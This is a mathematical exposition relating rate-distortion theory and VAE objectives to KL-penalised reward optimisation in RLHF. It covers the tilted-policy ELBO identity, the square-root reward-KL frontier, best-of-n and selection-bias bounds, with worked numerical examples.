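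The target-rate objective is also flat above the target. On the diagonal, it equals H + R₀ − 2R below the target, so it falls as the rate rises, and H − R₀ at every rate above it. Minimising the objective therefore rules out rates below 0.5 nats but does not distinguish 0.5 from 0.6. Multiplying the penalty by any number greater than 1 would make the target the unique optimum.

### Tracing the whole curve

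Later work made the curve faster to trace. Bae, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Rate VAE*, added small components that rescale each layer of the network according to log τ. Training draws a new weight between 0.01 and 10 at each step, so a single run covers the whole range and the user can choose a weight afterwards. In one comparison, this took 5,040 seconds, while eight separate β-VAEs took 38,492 seconds. Across image and text tasks, the resulting curves were about as good as those from separate runs, and sometimes better. Rezende and Viola (2018), in *Taming VAEs*, replaced the hand-tuned weight with explicit constraints. Their algorithm, GECO, adjusts the multiplier during training. *Learning Hierarchical Priors in VAEs* (2019) describes this as a descent–ascent search. *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the weight is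 still typically set by hand, in which case the KL term acts as a penalty rather than a constraint.

Even a complete rate–distortion curve doesn't show which point is most useful. In experiments from *Operational Indirect Rate-Distortion Functions for Classification Tasks* (2026), reconstruction quality kept improving as the rate increased, but classification accuracy peaked at about 30 bits (21 nats) and then fell towards a lower plateau.

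### The classical Gaussian curve

Many VAEs measure reconstruction error as squared error, which corresponds to a Gaussian decoder with a fixed variance s². The negative log-probability is then the squared error divided by 2s², plus a constant. Minimising D + τR is therefore equivalent to minimising squared error + 2s²τR, so only the product s²τ matters. Kim and Lee (2024), in *Beta-Sigma VAE*, point out that a reported weight can't be interpreted without knowing the variance. They let the model learn the variance, so that the weight can be varied to trace the rate–distortion curve.

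Squared error also gives the best-known curve in classical rate–distortion theory. The rate–distortion function is the smallest mutual information between a source and its reconstruction that keeps the average distortion at or below D. As Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Learn-to-Compute Paradigms for Rate-Distortion-Type Problems*, explain, training β-VAE-type models at different weights traces an upper bound on this function. For a Gaussian source with variance σ² and squared error D no larger than σ²,

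R = ½ log(σ²/D), or equivalently D = σ² exp(−2R).

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluating R(D). Lossy Source-Channel separation* proves that the lowest rate at which a Gaussian source with variance σ² can be reconstructed with mean squared error D is ½ log(σ²/D). To achieve this rate, the source can be written as a reconstruction with variance σ² − D plus independent Gaussian noise with variance D. The mutual information between the source and the reconstruction is then the entropy of the source minus the entropy of the noise, which equals ½ log(σ²/D). No scheme can use a lower rate, because a Gaussian error has the largest entropy of any error with mean square D and so leaves the least information to send.

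Each additional nat divides the squared error by e² ≈ 7.4. The reduction in error, σ²(1 − exp(−2R)), looks quite different from a square root:

| Rate (nats) | Error removed, as a share of σ² | Square-root curve, scaled to match at 1 nat |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.0% | 8.6% |
| 0.04 | 7.7% | 17% |
| 1 | 86% | 86% |
| 4 | 99.97% | 173% |

Quadrupling the rate from 0.01 to 0.04 nats almost quadruples the error removed, whereas square-root growth would only double it. At higher rates the Gaussian curve levels off because little error is left to remove, while a square root keeps growing. The slope of the Gaussian curve is −2D, so a weight τ below 2σ² selects exactly one point, D = τ/2, without the ambiguity that arises on the diagonal.

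The exponential form is not peculiar to Gaussian sources. For a source with variance σ² and a KL divergence δ from the Gaussian with the same mean and variance, the bounds in the MIT notes can be rearranged as

σ² exp(−2R − 2δ) ≤ D ≤ σ² exp(−2R).

For a uniform distribution, δ is about 0.18 nats, so the lowest achievable squared error at each rate is between 70% and 100% of the Gaussian value.

Wu and colleagues tested three neural methods for estimating the rate–distortion curve on a five-dimensional Gaussian source. The VAE-based method stayed close to the theoretical curve at every rate tested, because its Gaussian encoder and prior include the optimal solution. The other two deviated from it at high rates, where their estimates depend on averages of exponentials that are hard to compute from samples.

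Changing the loss changes the shape of the rate–distortion curve even when the source stays the same. Under log loss, Xu and colleagues' result gives a straight line instead of the Gaussian source's exponential curve, although the rate is still the mutual information.

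## What the KL term counts when a policy is optimised for reward

In reward optimisation the loss is minus the proxy reward, and the KL term measures divergence from a reference policy instead of from a prior over codes. The penalised objective has the same algebraic form as the VAE objective, so it is also an ELBO. But the KL term doesn't necessarily mean the same thing in both, because what it counts depends on the information that went into the reference policy.

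### The penalised objective as an ELBO

For a single prompt, let Z be the mean of exp(r/τ) under the reference policy. The exponentially tilted policy is then

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/τ) / Z,

and taking logarithms gives r(y) = τ log [π*(y)/π₀(y)] + τ log Z. Average this over the responses of any policy π and subtract τ KL(π‖π₀) from both sides. The reference policy cancels on the right, leaving

E_π[r] − τ KL(π‖π₀) = τ log Z − τ KL(π‖π*).

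Only the last term depends on π. It is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*. Therefore

max over π of (E_π[r] − τ KL(π‖π₀)) = τ log E_ref[exp(r/τ)],

where E_ref is the mean under the reference policy. The proof needs Z to be finite and nothing else. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains a version for whole agent trajectories and notes that the same argument justifies variational inference in general.

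In the three-response example, with rewards 0, 1 and 2 and τ = 1.44, Z is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 4 = 2. The maximum score is τ ln Z = 1.44 × 0.693 = 1.00, which matches the tilted policy's score. The policy that always answers C has a KL divergence of 0.693 nats from the tilted policy, so it scores 1.44 × 0.693 = 1.00 below the maximum, which is 0.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the identity statistically. It introduces a binary variable O, for "optimal", which equals 1 with probability exp(r(y)/τ) given the response y (the paper sets τ = 1). The probability that O = 1 under the reference policy is then Z. The penalised objective divided by τ is a lower bound on log Z, just as the ELBO is a lower bound on log p(x). By Bayes' rule, the tilted policy is the posterior distribution of responses given O = 1.

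A probability can't exceed one, so this reading requires rewards of zero or less. If the reward has a maximum, subtracting it meets this requirement without changing the tilted policy. In the example, the shifted rewards are −2, −1 and 0, and the probabilities that O = 1 are ¼, ½ and 1. A filter that keeps A a quarter of the time, B half the time and C always would keep half of the reference policy's draws. Among the draws it keeps, A, B and C have probabilities ¼, ¼ and ½, the same as under the tilted policy. If rewards have no upper limit, no such filter exists, but the identity still holds as long as Z is finite.

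Korbak and colleagues use the posterior to explain why the KL penalty is there. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. With it, the best policy keeps some probability on every response that the reference policy could give. They also argue that RLHF owes its success to matching a target distribution, not to maximising reward. As evidence they cite generative distributional control, which minimises a KL divergence in the opposite direction and gets comparable results, although it is not equivalent to reinforcement learning.

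Gao and colleagues' experiments count against the stronger claim. Most of their RL runs had no KL penalty, yet gold reward still rose substantially before peaking. K is well defined in these runs, but the objective doesn't push the policy towards a tilted reference. For these runs, the ELBO describes the best possible policy at each K rather than the path training takes.

A policy π that uses no more KL than the tilted policy π* and earns almost as much mean reward must also be close to it. If π's mean reward is lower by ε, its divergence from π* is at most ε/τ, as Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*. This follows from the identity, because τ KL(π‖π*) is the difference between the two policies' penalised scores. In the example, best-of-four uses slightly less KL than the tilted policy with τ = 0.72 and earns 0.015 less proxy reward. Its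 divergence from the tilted policy is therefore at most 0.021 nats, and the actual value is 0.019.

### Matching the terms

| Variational autoencoder | Reward optimisation |
|---|---|
| Data point x | Prompt x |
| Code z | Response y |
| Encoder | Policy π |
| Prior over codes | Reference policy π₀ |
| Log-probability that the decoder gives to x | Proxy reward |
| Distortion D | Minus the mean proxy reward |
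| Rate R | K |
| Weight on the rate, τ | KL coefficient, τ |
| Exact posterior over codes (τ = 1) | Tilted policy π* |
| Log-probability of the data, log p(x) (τ = 1) | τ log Z |

The negated reward is an unusual distortion because it can be negative and has no natural zero. Yang and colleagues give it a more familiar form by turning the reward r into a probability distribution proportional to exp(r). The negative log-probability of a response under that distribution equals its negated reward plus a constant, so maximising mean reward is the same as minimising a log loss.

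The fourth row does not show that a VAE's prior is the same for every data point, whereas a reference policy's distribution over responses depends on the prompt. Because of this difference, "rate" can have three meanings in reward optimisation, which hold under different conditions.

### Excess code length

An efficient code for a known distribution gives an outcome of probability p a codeword of length −log p, so common outcomes get short codewords. In *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, Tishby and Polani describe KL divergence as the average extra length from designing the code for the wrong distribution.

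In the three-response example, a code designed for the reference policy gives A one bit and B and C two bits each. The tilted policy produces A, B and C with probabilities ¼, ¼ and ½, so its responses take 1.75 bits on average under this code. A code designed for the tilted policy would give C one bit and A and B two bits each, for an average of 1.5 bits. The excess of 0.25 bits, or 0.173 nats, is K.

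This meaning holds for every policy and reference policy, as long as the sender and receiver both know the prompt. But excess length can differ from information gained. The policy that always answers C has an excess of two bits per response, even though anyone who knows the policy learns nothing from its answers.

In compression, rate is usually measured per symbol in a long sequence, while K is measured per response. A fixed budget of 10 nats allows an average of 0.1 nats per token in a 100-token response but only 0.01 in a 1,000-token response. Theoretical work on long responses therefore lets the budget grow with length. Yang and colleagues use a budget of mδ nats for a response of m tokens, and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* uses the same scaling for models in which each token depends on earlier ones.

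### Information about the prompt

In a VAE the rate is also an upper limit on how much the code conveys about the data point. The same is true in reward optimisation if the reference distribution ignores the prompt. Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar (2025), in *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One*, start from such an objective, with a single prior ζ(y) over responses to all prompts. Splitting the average KL as before gives

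average KL(π(y|x)‖ζ(y)) = I(X;Y) + KL(π(y)‖ζ(y)),

where π(y) is the policy's average output over all prompts. The average KL is therefore at least as large as the mutual information between prompt and response.

Tutunov and colleagues then optimise the prior as well as the policy. The best prior is π(y), which removes the second term and leaves only the penalty on mutual information. As they point out, this is a rate–distortion problem. The policy is a channel with limited capacity, and it gets the most reward by using only the details of the prompt that affect the reward.

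An ordinary reference policy's responses depend on the prompt, so K does not bound the information that a policy's responses carry about the prompt. Suppose that two equally likely prompts ask for the capitals of France and Japan. The reference policy answers correctly 98% of the time and otherwise declines, using the same sentence for both prompts. Its K is zero, but its responses carry 0.98 × log 2 = 0.68 nats about the prompt. A policy that always declines with that sentence carries no information about the prompt, yet its K is log 50 = 3.9 nats.

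Tutunov and colleagues recover standard DPO by setting ζ equal to the reference policy, which depends on the prompt. The formula for the optimal policy still holds because its derivation handles each prompt separately, but the mutual-information argument fails, so it can't justify the KL penalty in standard DPO or RLHF.

The meaning of the KL term depends on the prior, which differs among DPO variants. For R-DPO, the prior is the reference policy multiplied by a factor that shrinks as responses get longer. Keeping the original reference and subtracting a length penalty from the reward would give the same optimum, since the tilted policy depends only on the product π₀ exp(r/τ). The value of the KL term would differ, however, because it would measure divergence from a different prior. For DICE, the prior is the policy from the previous round of training, so the KL term counts only the latest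 round's change.

### Information about the reward data

The remaining meaning fits RLHF better. It concerns what responses convey about the preference data behind the proxy reward. Let T be the labelled comparisons. A different T would have produced a different reward model and therefore a different policy, π(y|x,T). Let π̄(y|x) be the average of these policies over the datasets that might have been collected. As with the VAE rate, inserting π̄ into the logarithm splits it into two parts:

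log (π/π₀) = log (π/π̄) + log (π̄/π₀).

Averaged over prompts, datasets and responses, the first part is the mutual information between the response and the data, given the prompt. If π₀ does not depend on T, the second part involves only the prompt and the response. Averaging over datasets then replaces π with π̄, so that

average K = I(Y;T|X) + average KL(π̄‖π₀).

Both terms on the right are non-negative, so on average a response conveys at most K nats about the preference data. The same limit applies to the gold rewards if the policy learns about them only from that data.

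A small example shows how loose this limit can be. The reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼, and a single label is equally likely to favour B or C. Training produces the probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼ if the label favours B, and ¼, ¼ and ½ if it favours C. Both policies have K = 0.173 nats. Their average is ¼, ⅜ and ⅜, which has a KL divergence of 0.131 nats from the reference policy, so the response conveys only 0.042 nats about the label. About three quarters of K comes from the move away from A, which happens whether the label favours B or C.

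Aouad and colleagues build their theory of reward optimisation on this kind of reference policy, which they call reward-blind. It may depend on which pairs of responses the annotators compared, but not on the gold rewards. They use the chain rule for KL divergence to show that K equals the divergence between two joint distributions of rewards, data, prompt and chosen response, one under the optimised policy and one under the reference policy. The two distributions differ only in how the response is chosen.

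The condition can fail in practice. If developers fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses from the same comparisons, some information about the labels is already in π₀ and K doesn't count it. In the extreme case, a developer trains on T, uses the result as the reference policy and does no further training, so K is zero even though the responses depend on the labels. If each round of training uses a new reference policy, the KL from the latest reference limits only the information responses carry about the new labels, given the old data.

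The limit is also per response and averaged over possible datasets. A thousand independent responses could convey up to 1,000 times K, and the model's weights could reveal more. Measuring K in one training run can't show how much that run's responses reveal about its dataset, because the calculation needs the policies that other datasets would have produced.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove a related worst-case limit in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF*. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if changing one entry in its data multiplies the probability of any set of outputs by at most exp(ε). They observe that, apart from the extra factor π₀, the tilted policy has the same form as the exponential mechanism, a standard way of making a private choice. Sampling one response from the tilted policy is therefore private without added noise.

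The tilting formula gives the size of the guarantee. If changing one label can alter each response's reward by at most Δ, then exp(r/τ) and Z each change by a factor of at most exp(Δ/τ), so ε = 2Δ/τ. With Δ = 0.01 and τ = 0.1, no response's probability changes by more than a factor of about 1.22. This guarantee depends on τ, whereas K limits the average information about the whole dataset. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the proxy reward is linear in known features, and their guarantee covers a policy at its exact optimum, which practical training may not reach.

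### Decisions as rate-limited channels

The link between rate–distortion theory and decision-making is much older than RLHF. According to *An information-theoretic account of semantic interference in word production* (2020), Shannon's 1959 paper on rate–distortion theory mentioned a connection with control in passing. Later researchers made the connection precise by treating a policy as a communication channel from an agent's observations to its actions.

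In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) use the penalised objective to model bounded rationality, meaning decisions by agents with limited time and computing power. They assume that the penalty for narrowing down a set of possibilities depends only on the probability of the part that remains, that it adds up over successive steps, and that it is larger for less probable outcomes. The only penalty with these properties is a multiple of the negative log probability. An agent that starts from habitual behaviour π₀ and incurs this penalty for changing it maximises expected utility minus a multiple of KL. Its best behaviour is an exponentially tilted version of π₀.

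Ortega and Braun interpret τ log Z as a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed payoff that is worth as much to the agent as being allowed to choose. In the three-response example, it approaches the reference policy's mean reward of 0.75 when τ is very large, because the KL penalty keeps the agent close to that policy. As τ falls to zero, the penalty vanishes and the certainty equivalent approaches 2, the reward of the best response.

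Tishby and Polani extended the trade-off to sequences of decisions. In their example, an agent crosses a maze and loses one point per step until it reaches a target. When it can use almost no information, it wanders nearly at random and arrives late. As the limit on information rises, its route gets shorter, and the plot of reward against information has the form of a rate–distortion curve. Their measure is broader than K because it includes information that the environment processes as it responds to actions. Their prior over actions is the policy averaged over states, so it does not depend on the current state. The part of their measure due to the agent's own choices therefore corresponds to information about the prompt, not to K.

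In other work on bounded rationality, the meaning of the KL term depends on whether the prior is fixed or optimised. *Adaptive information-theoretic bounded rational decision-making with parametric priors* (2015) limits how many bits an agent may move from its prior behaviour in each decision. With a fixed prior, an ordinary KL divergence measures this movement. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) shows that when the prior is also optimised, it equals the average behaviour and the KL term becomes mutual information. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a standard method for computing rate–distortion curves, finds the solution by alternately updating the policy and the prior.

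RLHF with a frozen reference policy is the fixed-prior case. The counterpart of the optimised prior is the average policy π̄, which is the reference policy that minimises K for a given collection of datasets. In the single-label example, replacing the reference policy with π̄ would reduce K from 0.173 to 0.042 nats without changing either trained policy.

*Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (2018) comes closest to the preference-data meaning. Its agent doesn't know which environment it is in, and the rate is the information its chosen action carries about that environment. The rate–distortion function is the least new information the agent must gather to make a decision of a given quality. Preference labels play a similar role in RLHF, since they give the policy information about which of many possible reward functions it faces.

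Bounded-rationality theories use KL or mutual information to measure computation, which doesn't carry over to language models. A trained language model needs the same computation for each token whether its K is 1 nat or 100, so K doesn't measure the computation needed to produce an answer. Best-of-n needs more computation as K rises, but the computation grows roughly in proportion to exp(K), not K.

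### Where the correspondence breaks

In a VAE, the encoder, the decoder and often the prior are learned together. In reward optimisation, usually only the policy changes, while the proxy reward and the reference policy stay fixed. Improving a VAE's ELBO can therefore mean learning a better model of the data, whereas improving the penalised objective only brings the policy closer to a target, π*, that the reward model and τ have already determined. Reducing KL(π‖π*) therefore cannot correct a badly chosen target. Korbak and colleagues see the fixed target as an advantage because it separates the problem of choosing the wrong target from that of failing to reach it.

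The lower half of the sandwich bound, H − D ≤ I, also has no counterpart. The bound holds because a decoder's probabilities for all data points add up to one, which ties distortion to the data's entropy H. Rewards have no such constraint. Doubling every reward and τ together doubles the distortion but leaves the optimal policy and K unchanged. So there is no fixed total, like H, to divide between reward and KL.

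A VAE and a language model policy also differ at zero rate. A zero-rate VAE has a code that ignores its input, which is usually a failure. *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities* (2013) similarly finds that, with an optimised prior, a zero-rate decision-maker has the same distribution of responses for every observation. A language model with K = 0 is the reference policy. Its responses still depend on the prompt and may already be useful, so a small K doesn't mean that optimisation has gone wrong.

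A third difference makes the developer's choice easier. In reward optimisation with a fixed reference policy, two policies cannot tie for the best penalised score at any positive τ, whereas a whole range of rates ties on the VAE diagonal at τ = 1. KL divergence from a fixed distribution is strictly convex, so an even mixture of two different policies has their average reward but less than their average KL. If two policies tied for the best score, their mixture would score higher than both.

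The slope of the reward–KL frontier confirms this. As 1/τ increases, the tilted policy's mean reward rises at a rate equal to V, the variance of the reward under that policy, and K rises at the rate V/τ. The frontier's slope is therefore V divided by V/τ, or τ. It falls steadily as K grows, so each K corresponds to exactly one τ. In the three-response example, lowering τ from 1.44 to 0.72 raises the mean reward by 0.386 and K by 0.390 nats. The average slope is 0.99 per nat, which lies between the two values of τ.

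Yang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the budget form, in which each budget has a unique optimal policy. Their budget applies to each prompt separately, so each prompt gets its own τ, whereas a budget on the average over prompts gives all prompts the same τ. A real network can't represent every possible policy, so the curve of the best reward it can reach at each K may have dents or straight stretches. The match between τ and K can then fail before the frontier becomes flat.

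The most serious difference is in the distortion. A VAE's reconstruction error compares the output with the data point. In RLHF, the measured distortion is minus the proxy reward, while the developer cares about the gold reward. Even the human judgements behind the proxy are uncertain. Korbak and colleagues list agreement rates of 63% to 77% from three RLHF projects, either among annotators or between annotators and researchers.

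A policy that exactly solves the rate–distortion problem for the proxy reward can therefore have a lower gold reward than one that doesn't. In the three-response example, the tilted policy lies on the proxy frontier and best-of-four lies just below the frontier, but best-of-four has the higher gold reward.

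## Where the square root of KL comes from

The reward–KL frontier is the largest gain in reward that any policy can reach at each KL budget K. Its shape depends only on how reward varies among the reference policy's responses. For a wide class of reward distributions, the frontier grows like the square root of K when K is small.

In a simple example, the reference policy picks each of two responses with probability ½, and their rewards are 1 and −1. A new policy picks the better one with probability (1 + θ)/2, so its gain in mean reward is θ. For θ = 0.1, K is 0.005 nats, and for θ = 0.2 it is 0.020 nats. Doubling the gain quadruples K because K has its minimum, zero, at the reference policy. A small change of size θ raises K in proportion to θ², while the mean reward changes in proportion to θ.

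### Deriving the frontier

Take a single prompt, and let m₀ be the mean reward under the reference policy. With λ = 1/τ, define

ψ(λ) = log E_ref[exp(λ(r − m₀))].

This is the log moment generating function of the centred reward. The tilted policy π* satisfies

log [π*(y)/π₀(y)] = λ(r(y) − m₀) − ψ(λ).

The derivative of ψ is the mean of r − m₀ under the tilted policy, which is the gain. The mean of the log-ratio under the same policy is K. Therefore

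gain = ψ′(λ) and K = λψ′(λ) − ψ(λ).

In the three-response example with τ = 1.44, λ is 0.693, ψ(λ) is 0.173 and the gain is 0.5, which again gives K = 0.173 nats.

The second derivative of ψ is V, the variance of the reward under the tilted policy. *BRAT* (2026), a paper on training language models in several passes, uses this to write both quantities as integrals:

gain = ∫₀^λ V(t) dt and K = ∫₀^λ t V(t) dt.

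A further unit of reward therefore requires λ more nats of KL, which matches the slope of τ found earlier. λ is close to zero near the reference policy, so the first improvements in reward require almost no KL.

The second integral also limits how far the optimal policy can move under a given penalty. If rewards span a range b, their variance can't exceed b²/4, so K is at most b²/(8τ²). *Beyond Expectation* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning that takes account of rare outcomes, proves an equivalent inequality. In the three-response example, the range is 2, and at τ = 1.44 K is 0.17 nats, below the limit of 0.24.

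### Gaussian rewards and small budgets

Suppose the rewards of the reference policy's responses follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. Then ψ(λ) = σ²λ²/2, so

gain = σ²λ, K = σ²λ²/2, and gain = σ√(2K).

A KL of half a nat raises the mean reward by one standard deviation, two nats raise it by two, and eight nats by four. Tilting shifts the whole reward distribution upwards without changing its width, so the variance V stays at σ² and the gain is proportional to √K for every K.

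Other distributions follow the same law when K is small, provided that ψ is finite near zero. Expanding ψ in powers of λ and eliminating λ gives

gain ≈ σ√(2K) + (γσ/3)K,

where γ is the skewness of the reward under the reference policy. Positive skewness means a longer upper tail, which makes high rewards easier to reach. The rewards in the three-response example have a standard deviation of 0.83 and a skewness of 0.49:

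| K (nats) | Exact gain | σ√(2K) | With skewness term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0035 | 0.0700 | 0.0696 | 0.0701 |
| 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 1.39 | 1.25 | 1.38 | 1.57 |

The skewness term improves the estimate at very small K but makes it worse at larger K, where the fixed maximum reward starts to limit the gain. At 1.39 nats the policy always gives the best response, and both approximations exceed the largest possible gain.

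The square root at small K doesn't require an optimal policy. Let the new policy be π₀(y)(1 + t s(y)), where s describes the direction of the change and averages zero under the reference policy. For small t, K is about t² Var(s)/2 and the gain is t Cov(s, r). Eliminating t gives

gain ≈ ρσ√(2K),

where ρ is the correlation between s and the reward. Exponential tilting has ρ = 1. A change unrelated to reward has ρ = 0 and uses KL without any first-order gain.

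Bai and colleagues gave essentially this explanation for the straight lines in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They expected reward to be linear in a small policy change because nobody had yet optimised the initial policy for that reward. The formula also gives the slope, ρσ√2, so their roughly parallel lines for different policy sizes would mean that ρσ was similar across those policies.

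Bai and colleagues' inference that most of training stays in the region of small changes is less secure. At K = 10 nats, the log-ratio of the two policies averages 10 over the new policy's responses, so a typical response has become thousands of times more likely. The expansion above doesn't cover changes that large. If the line continues to tens of nats, it needs a further explanation, such as a reward distribution that stays close to Gaussian far into its upper tail.

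Long responses may help explain the long straight lines. Suppose the reward is a sum of m independent contributions, one per token, each with skewness 1. The skewness of the total is then 1/√m, and the correction to the square root, as a share of the leading term, is √(2K/m)/6. At 10 nats this is 75% for a single token but only 7% for 100 tokens. In the 100-token case, each token's distribution has changed little, even though the distribution over whole responses has changed a great deal. Real reward models don't simply add up independent contributions, so this explanation is possible but not demonstrated.

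### A ceiling for every algorithm

Mroueh shows that the square root is also an upper limit when the reward is sub-Gaussian under the reference policy, meaning that

ψ(λ) ≤ σ²λ²/2 for every λ.

Roughly, this requires the tails of the reward distribution to be no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ.

The proof is short. No policy can have a higher penalised score than the tilted policy, so for any policy and any λ > 0,

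λ × gain − K ≤ ψ(λ).

Dividing by λ and using the sub-Gaussian condition gives

gain ≤ K/λ + σ²λ/2.

The left-hand side doesn't depend on λ, so λ can take the value that makes the right-hand side smallest, √(2K)/σ. Both terms then equal σ√(K/2), and

gain ≤ σ√(2K).

The proof doesn't depend on how a developer obtained the policy, so the limit applies to PPO, best-of-n, direct preference optimisation and any future method. Mroueh notes that a better algorithm can't break the limit, and that only a reference policy with heavier reward tails would make it grow faster than √K. A reference policy with a larger σ would only make the line steeper. Bai and colleagues guessed that their line might be an upper bound, and they were close. Under these conditions there is an upper bound that is linear in √K, although a measured line can lie well below it.

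The σ in this bound can be larger than the standard deviation. In the three-response example, the tilted policy gains 0.500 at 0.173 nats, more than the 0.488 that the standard deviation would allow, because the upper tail is too long for a Gaussian with the same standard deviation to cover. For rewards in an interval of width b, the sub-Gaussian condition always holds with σ = b/2, which is 1 here and raises the bound to 0.589. Reward models usually end in a linear layer with unbounded output, as Mroueh points out, so a bound for sub-Gaussian rewards is more useful than one for bounded rewards.

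The ceiling can also be lower than σ√(2K) if the optimised policy's rewards have thin tails. Mroueh proves a second limit that uses the width of the reward distribution under the optimised policy and the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference policy to the optimised one. The two limits are equal for Gaussian rewards and exponential tilting.

### The same bound in selection bias

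The bound first appeared in work on statistics. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, studied what happens when an analyst looks at the data before choosing which result to report. In one of their examples, an analyst measures the correlation of each of 2,000 genes with weight change and reports the highest. That correlation will usually shrink in a new sample, because choosing the highest favours genes whose measurement errors happened to be large.

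Let T be the analyst's choice of which estimate to report, and let I be the mutual information between T and the full set of estimates. If every estimate has sub-Gaussian error with parameter σ, Russo and Zou prove that the average bias of the reported value is at most σ√(2I). The proof uses the same inequality as Mroueh's and minimises over the same free parameter. Suppose the analyst reports the highest of 2,000 independent estimates with identical Gaussian errors and no real effect. Each estimate is equally likely to be chosen, so I = log 2,000 = 7.6 nats and the bias is at most 3.9σ. As the number of estimates grows, the ratio of the actual bias to the bound approaches 1.

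A policy that favours high-reward responses resembles an analyst who reports the largest estimate, with the policy's gain corresponding to the analyst's bias. Aouad and colleagues trace the √K dependence to this earlier work and adapt the argument to unknown gold rewards. They model gold rewards as independent Gaussian variables and the reference policy as reward-blind. Any policy learned from preference data then has an average gold gain of at most σ√(2K). In this setting K also limits the information that a response carries about the rewards, so the bound directly relates gain to information.

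Selection can use information about the data without introducing bias. Russo and Zou describe an analyst who uses one estimate to decide which of the others to report. The choice depends entirely on the data, so I is large, but if the estimates are independent, the reported value has no bias. Similarly, in reward optimisation, Gao and colleagues describe policy changes that raise K without affecting reward.

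Russo and Zou also cover a procedure that picks at random from the k highest of N estimates, for which the ceiling is σ√(2 log(N/k)). Stiennon and colleagues plotted the mean reward of the top k of N samples against log(N/k), and Bai and colleagues later noticed that those results scaled much like their own training curves. For Gaussian rewards and a large sample, the top 13.5% (2 nats) averages 1.61σ above the mean, against a ceiling of 2σ. The top 0.1% (6.9 nats) averages 3.37σ, against a ceiling of 3.72σ. The average therefore approaches the ceiling slowly as the cut-off becomes stricter.

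*Dependence Measures Bounding the Exploration Bias for General Measurements* (2016) extends the result to other kinds of measurement, where the bound need not be a square root.

### Best-of-n against the ceiling

Best-of-n gets closer to the ceiling than the cut-off does. The table lists gains in standard deviations, assuming Gaussian rewards, with K = log n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | K (nats) | Best-of-n gain | Ceiling, √(2K) | Share of ceiling |
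|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 91% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 94% |

If rewards are Gaussian and equally spread on every prompt, no algorithm can therefore beat best-of-n by more than about 10% at the same K in this range. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n. Under these assumptions, best-of-n could reach roughly the same proxy reward or a higher one at the same K, so much of the extra KL must go into changes that have little to do with the reward.

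The policies can differ even when their mean rewards are similar. At equal K, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the tilted policy equals the gap in mean reward divided by τ, which is 0.11 nats for n = 4 and 0.67 nats for n = 1,000. The standard deviation of the rewards stays at 1 under the tilted policy but falls to about 0.35 under best-of-1,000. Best-of-n gives consistently high rewards, while tilting gives a mixture of ordinary and exceptionally high ones with a slightly higher mean.

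### Dividing a budget over prompts

Rewards vary more on some prompts than on others. A request for a poem may produce responses of very different quality, while a request for a capital city may produce nearly identical ones. Let σₓ be the standard deviation of the reward on prompt x under the reference policy. For Gaussian rewards and a single τ, the frontier gives

gain on x = σₓ²/τ and K on x = σₓ²/(2τ²).

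The optimal policy thus divides the budget in proportion to reward variance. Averaging over prompts and eliminating τ gives

mean gain = √(mean of σₓ²) × √(2K).

The square root survives the averaging, with the root mean square of σₓ in place of σ.

Suppose there are two equally common prompts, with σ of 1 and 3, and an average budget of 2 nats. The matching τ is 1.12. The first prompt gets 0.4 nats and gains 0.89, and the second gets 3.6 nats and gains 8.05, for a mean gain of 4.47. If each prompt got 2 nats, the gains would be 2 and 6, with a mean of 4.00. The equal split's mean gain is 11% lower because the last nat on the first prompt adds much less reward than the last nat on the second.

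Russo and Zou prove a bound of the same form for estimates with unequal error. It replaces σ with the root mean square of the error parameters of the analyst's selected estimates. The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which also shows that no other division of the KL budget does better.

Best-of-n with a fixed n always splits K equally across prompts, since K depends only on n when responses don't tie. In the two-prompt example, best-of-16 gains an average of 3.53, while the frontier at the same average K allows 4.28. It therefore reaches 82% of the ceiling instead of 92%. Sampling more responses on prompts with widely spread rewards would recover part of the difference.

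In data compression, the optimal division of a rate between sources also equalises slopes, but the split is different. For two Gaussian sources with standard deviations of 1 and 3, minimising squared error at an average rate of 2 nats gives 1.45 nats to the first and 2.55 to the second. Each extra nat removes most of a source's remaining error, so further nats soon bring little improvement, even for the wider source. On the Gaussian reward frontier, returns fall more slowly, and the prompt with more variance receives 90% of the budget.

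### Reward variance and training speed

The spread of rewards also affects training speed. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study policy gradient methods such as PPO. They define reward variance as the variance of the proxy reward over the policy's responses to one prompt. If the average reward variance over the training prompts is low at the start, the gradient is small, and so are the higher derivatives that could make it grow quickly. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is then at least proportional to this initial average to the power −⅓, so cutting the average by a factor of 100 raises the lower bound by a factor of about 4.6.

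The frontier gives a related result in nats. If the rewards on a prompt are Gaussian with variance σ², reaching a gain g takes a KL of at least g²/(2σ²) nats, so cutting the variance by a factor of 100 multiplies the KL needed for the same gain by 100. This bound applies to any policy, however long it trained, whereas the earlier result is about how long a particular kind of training takes.

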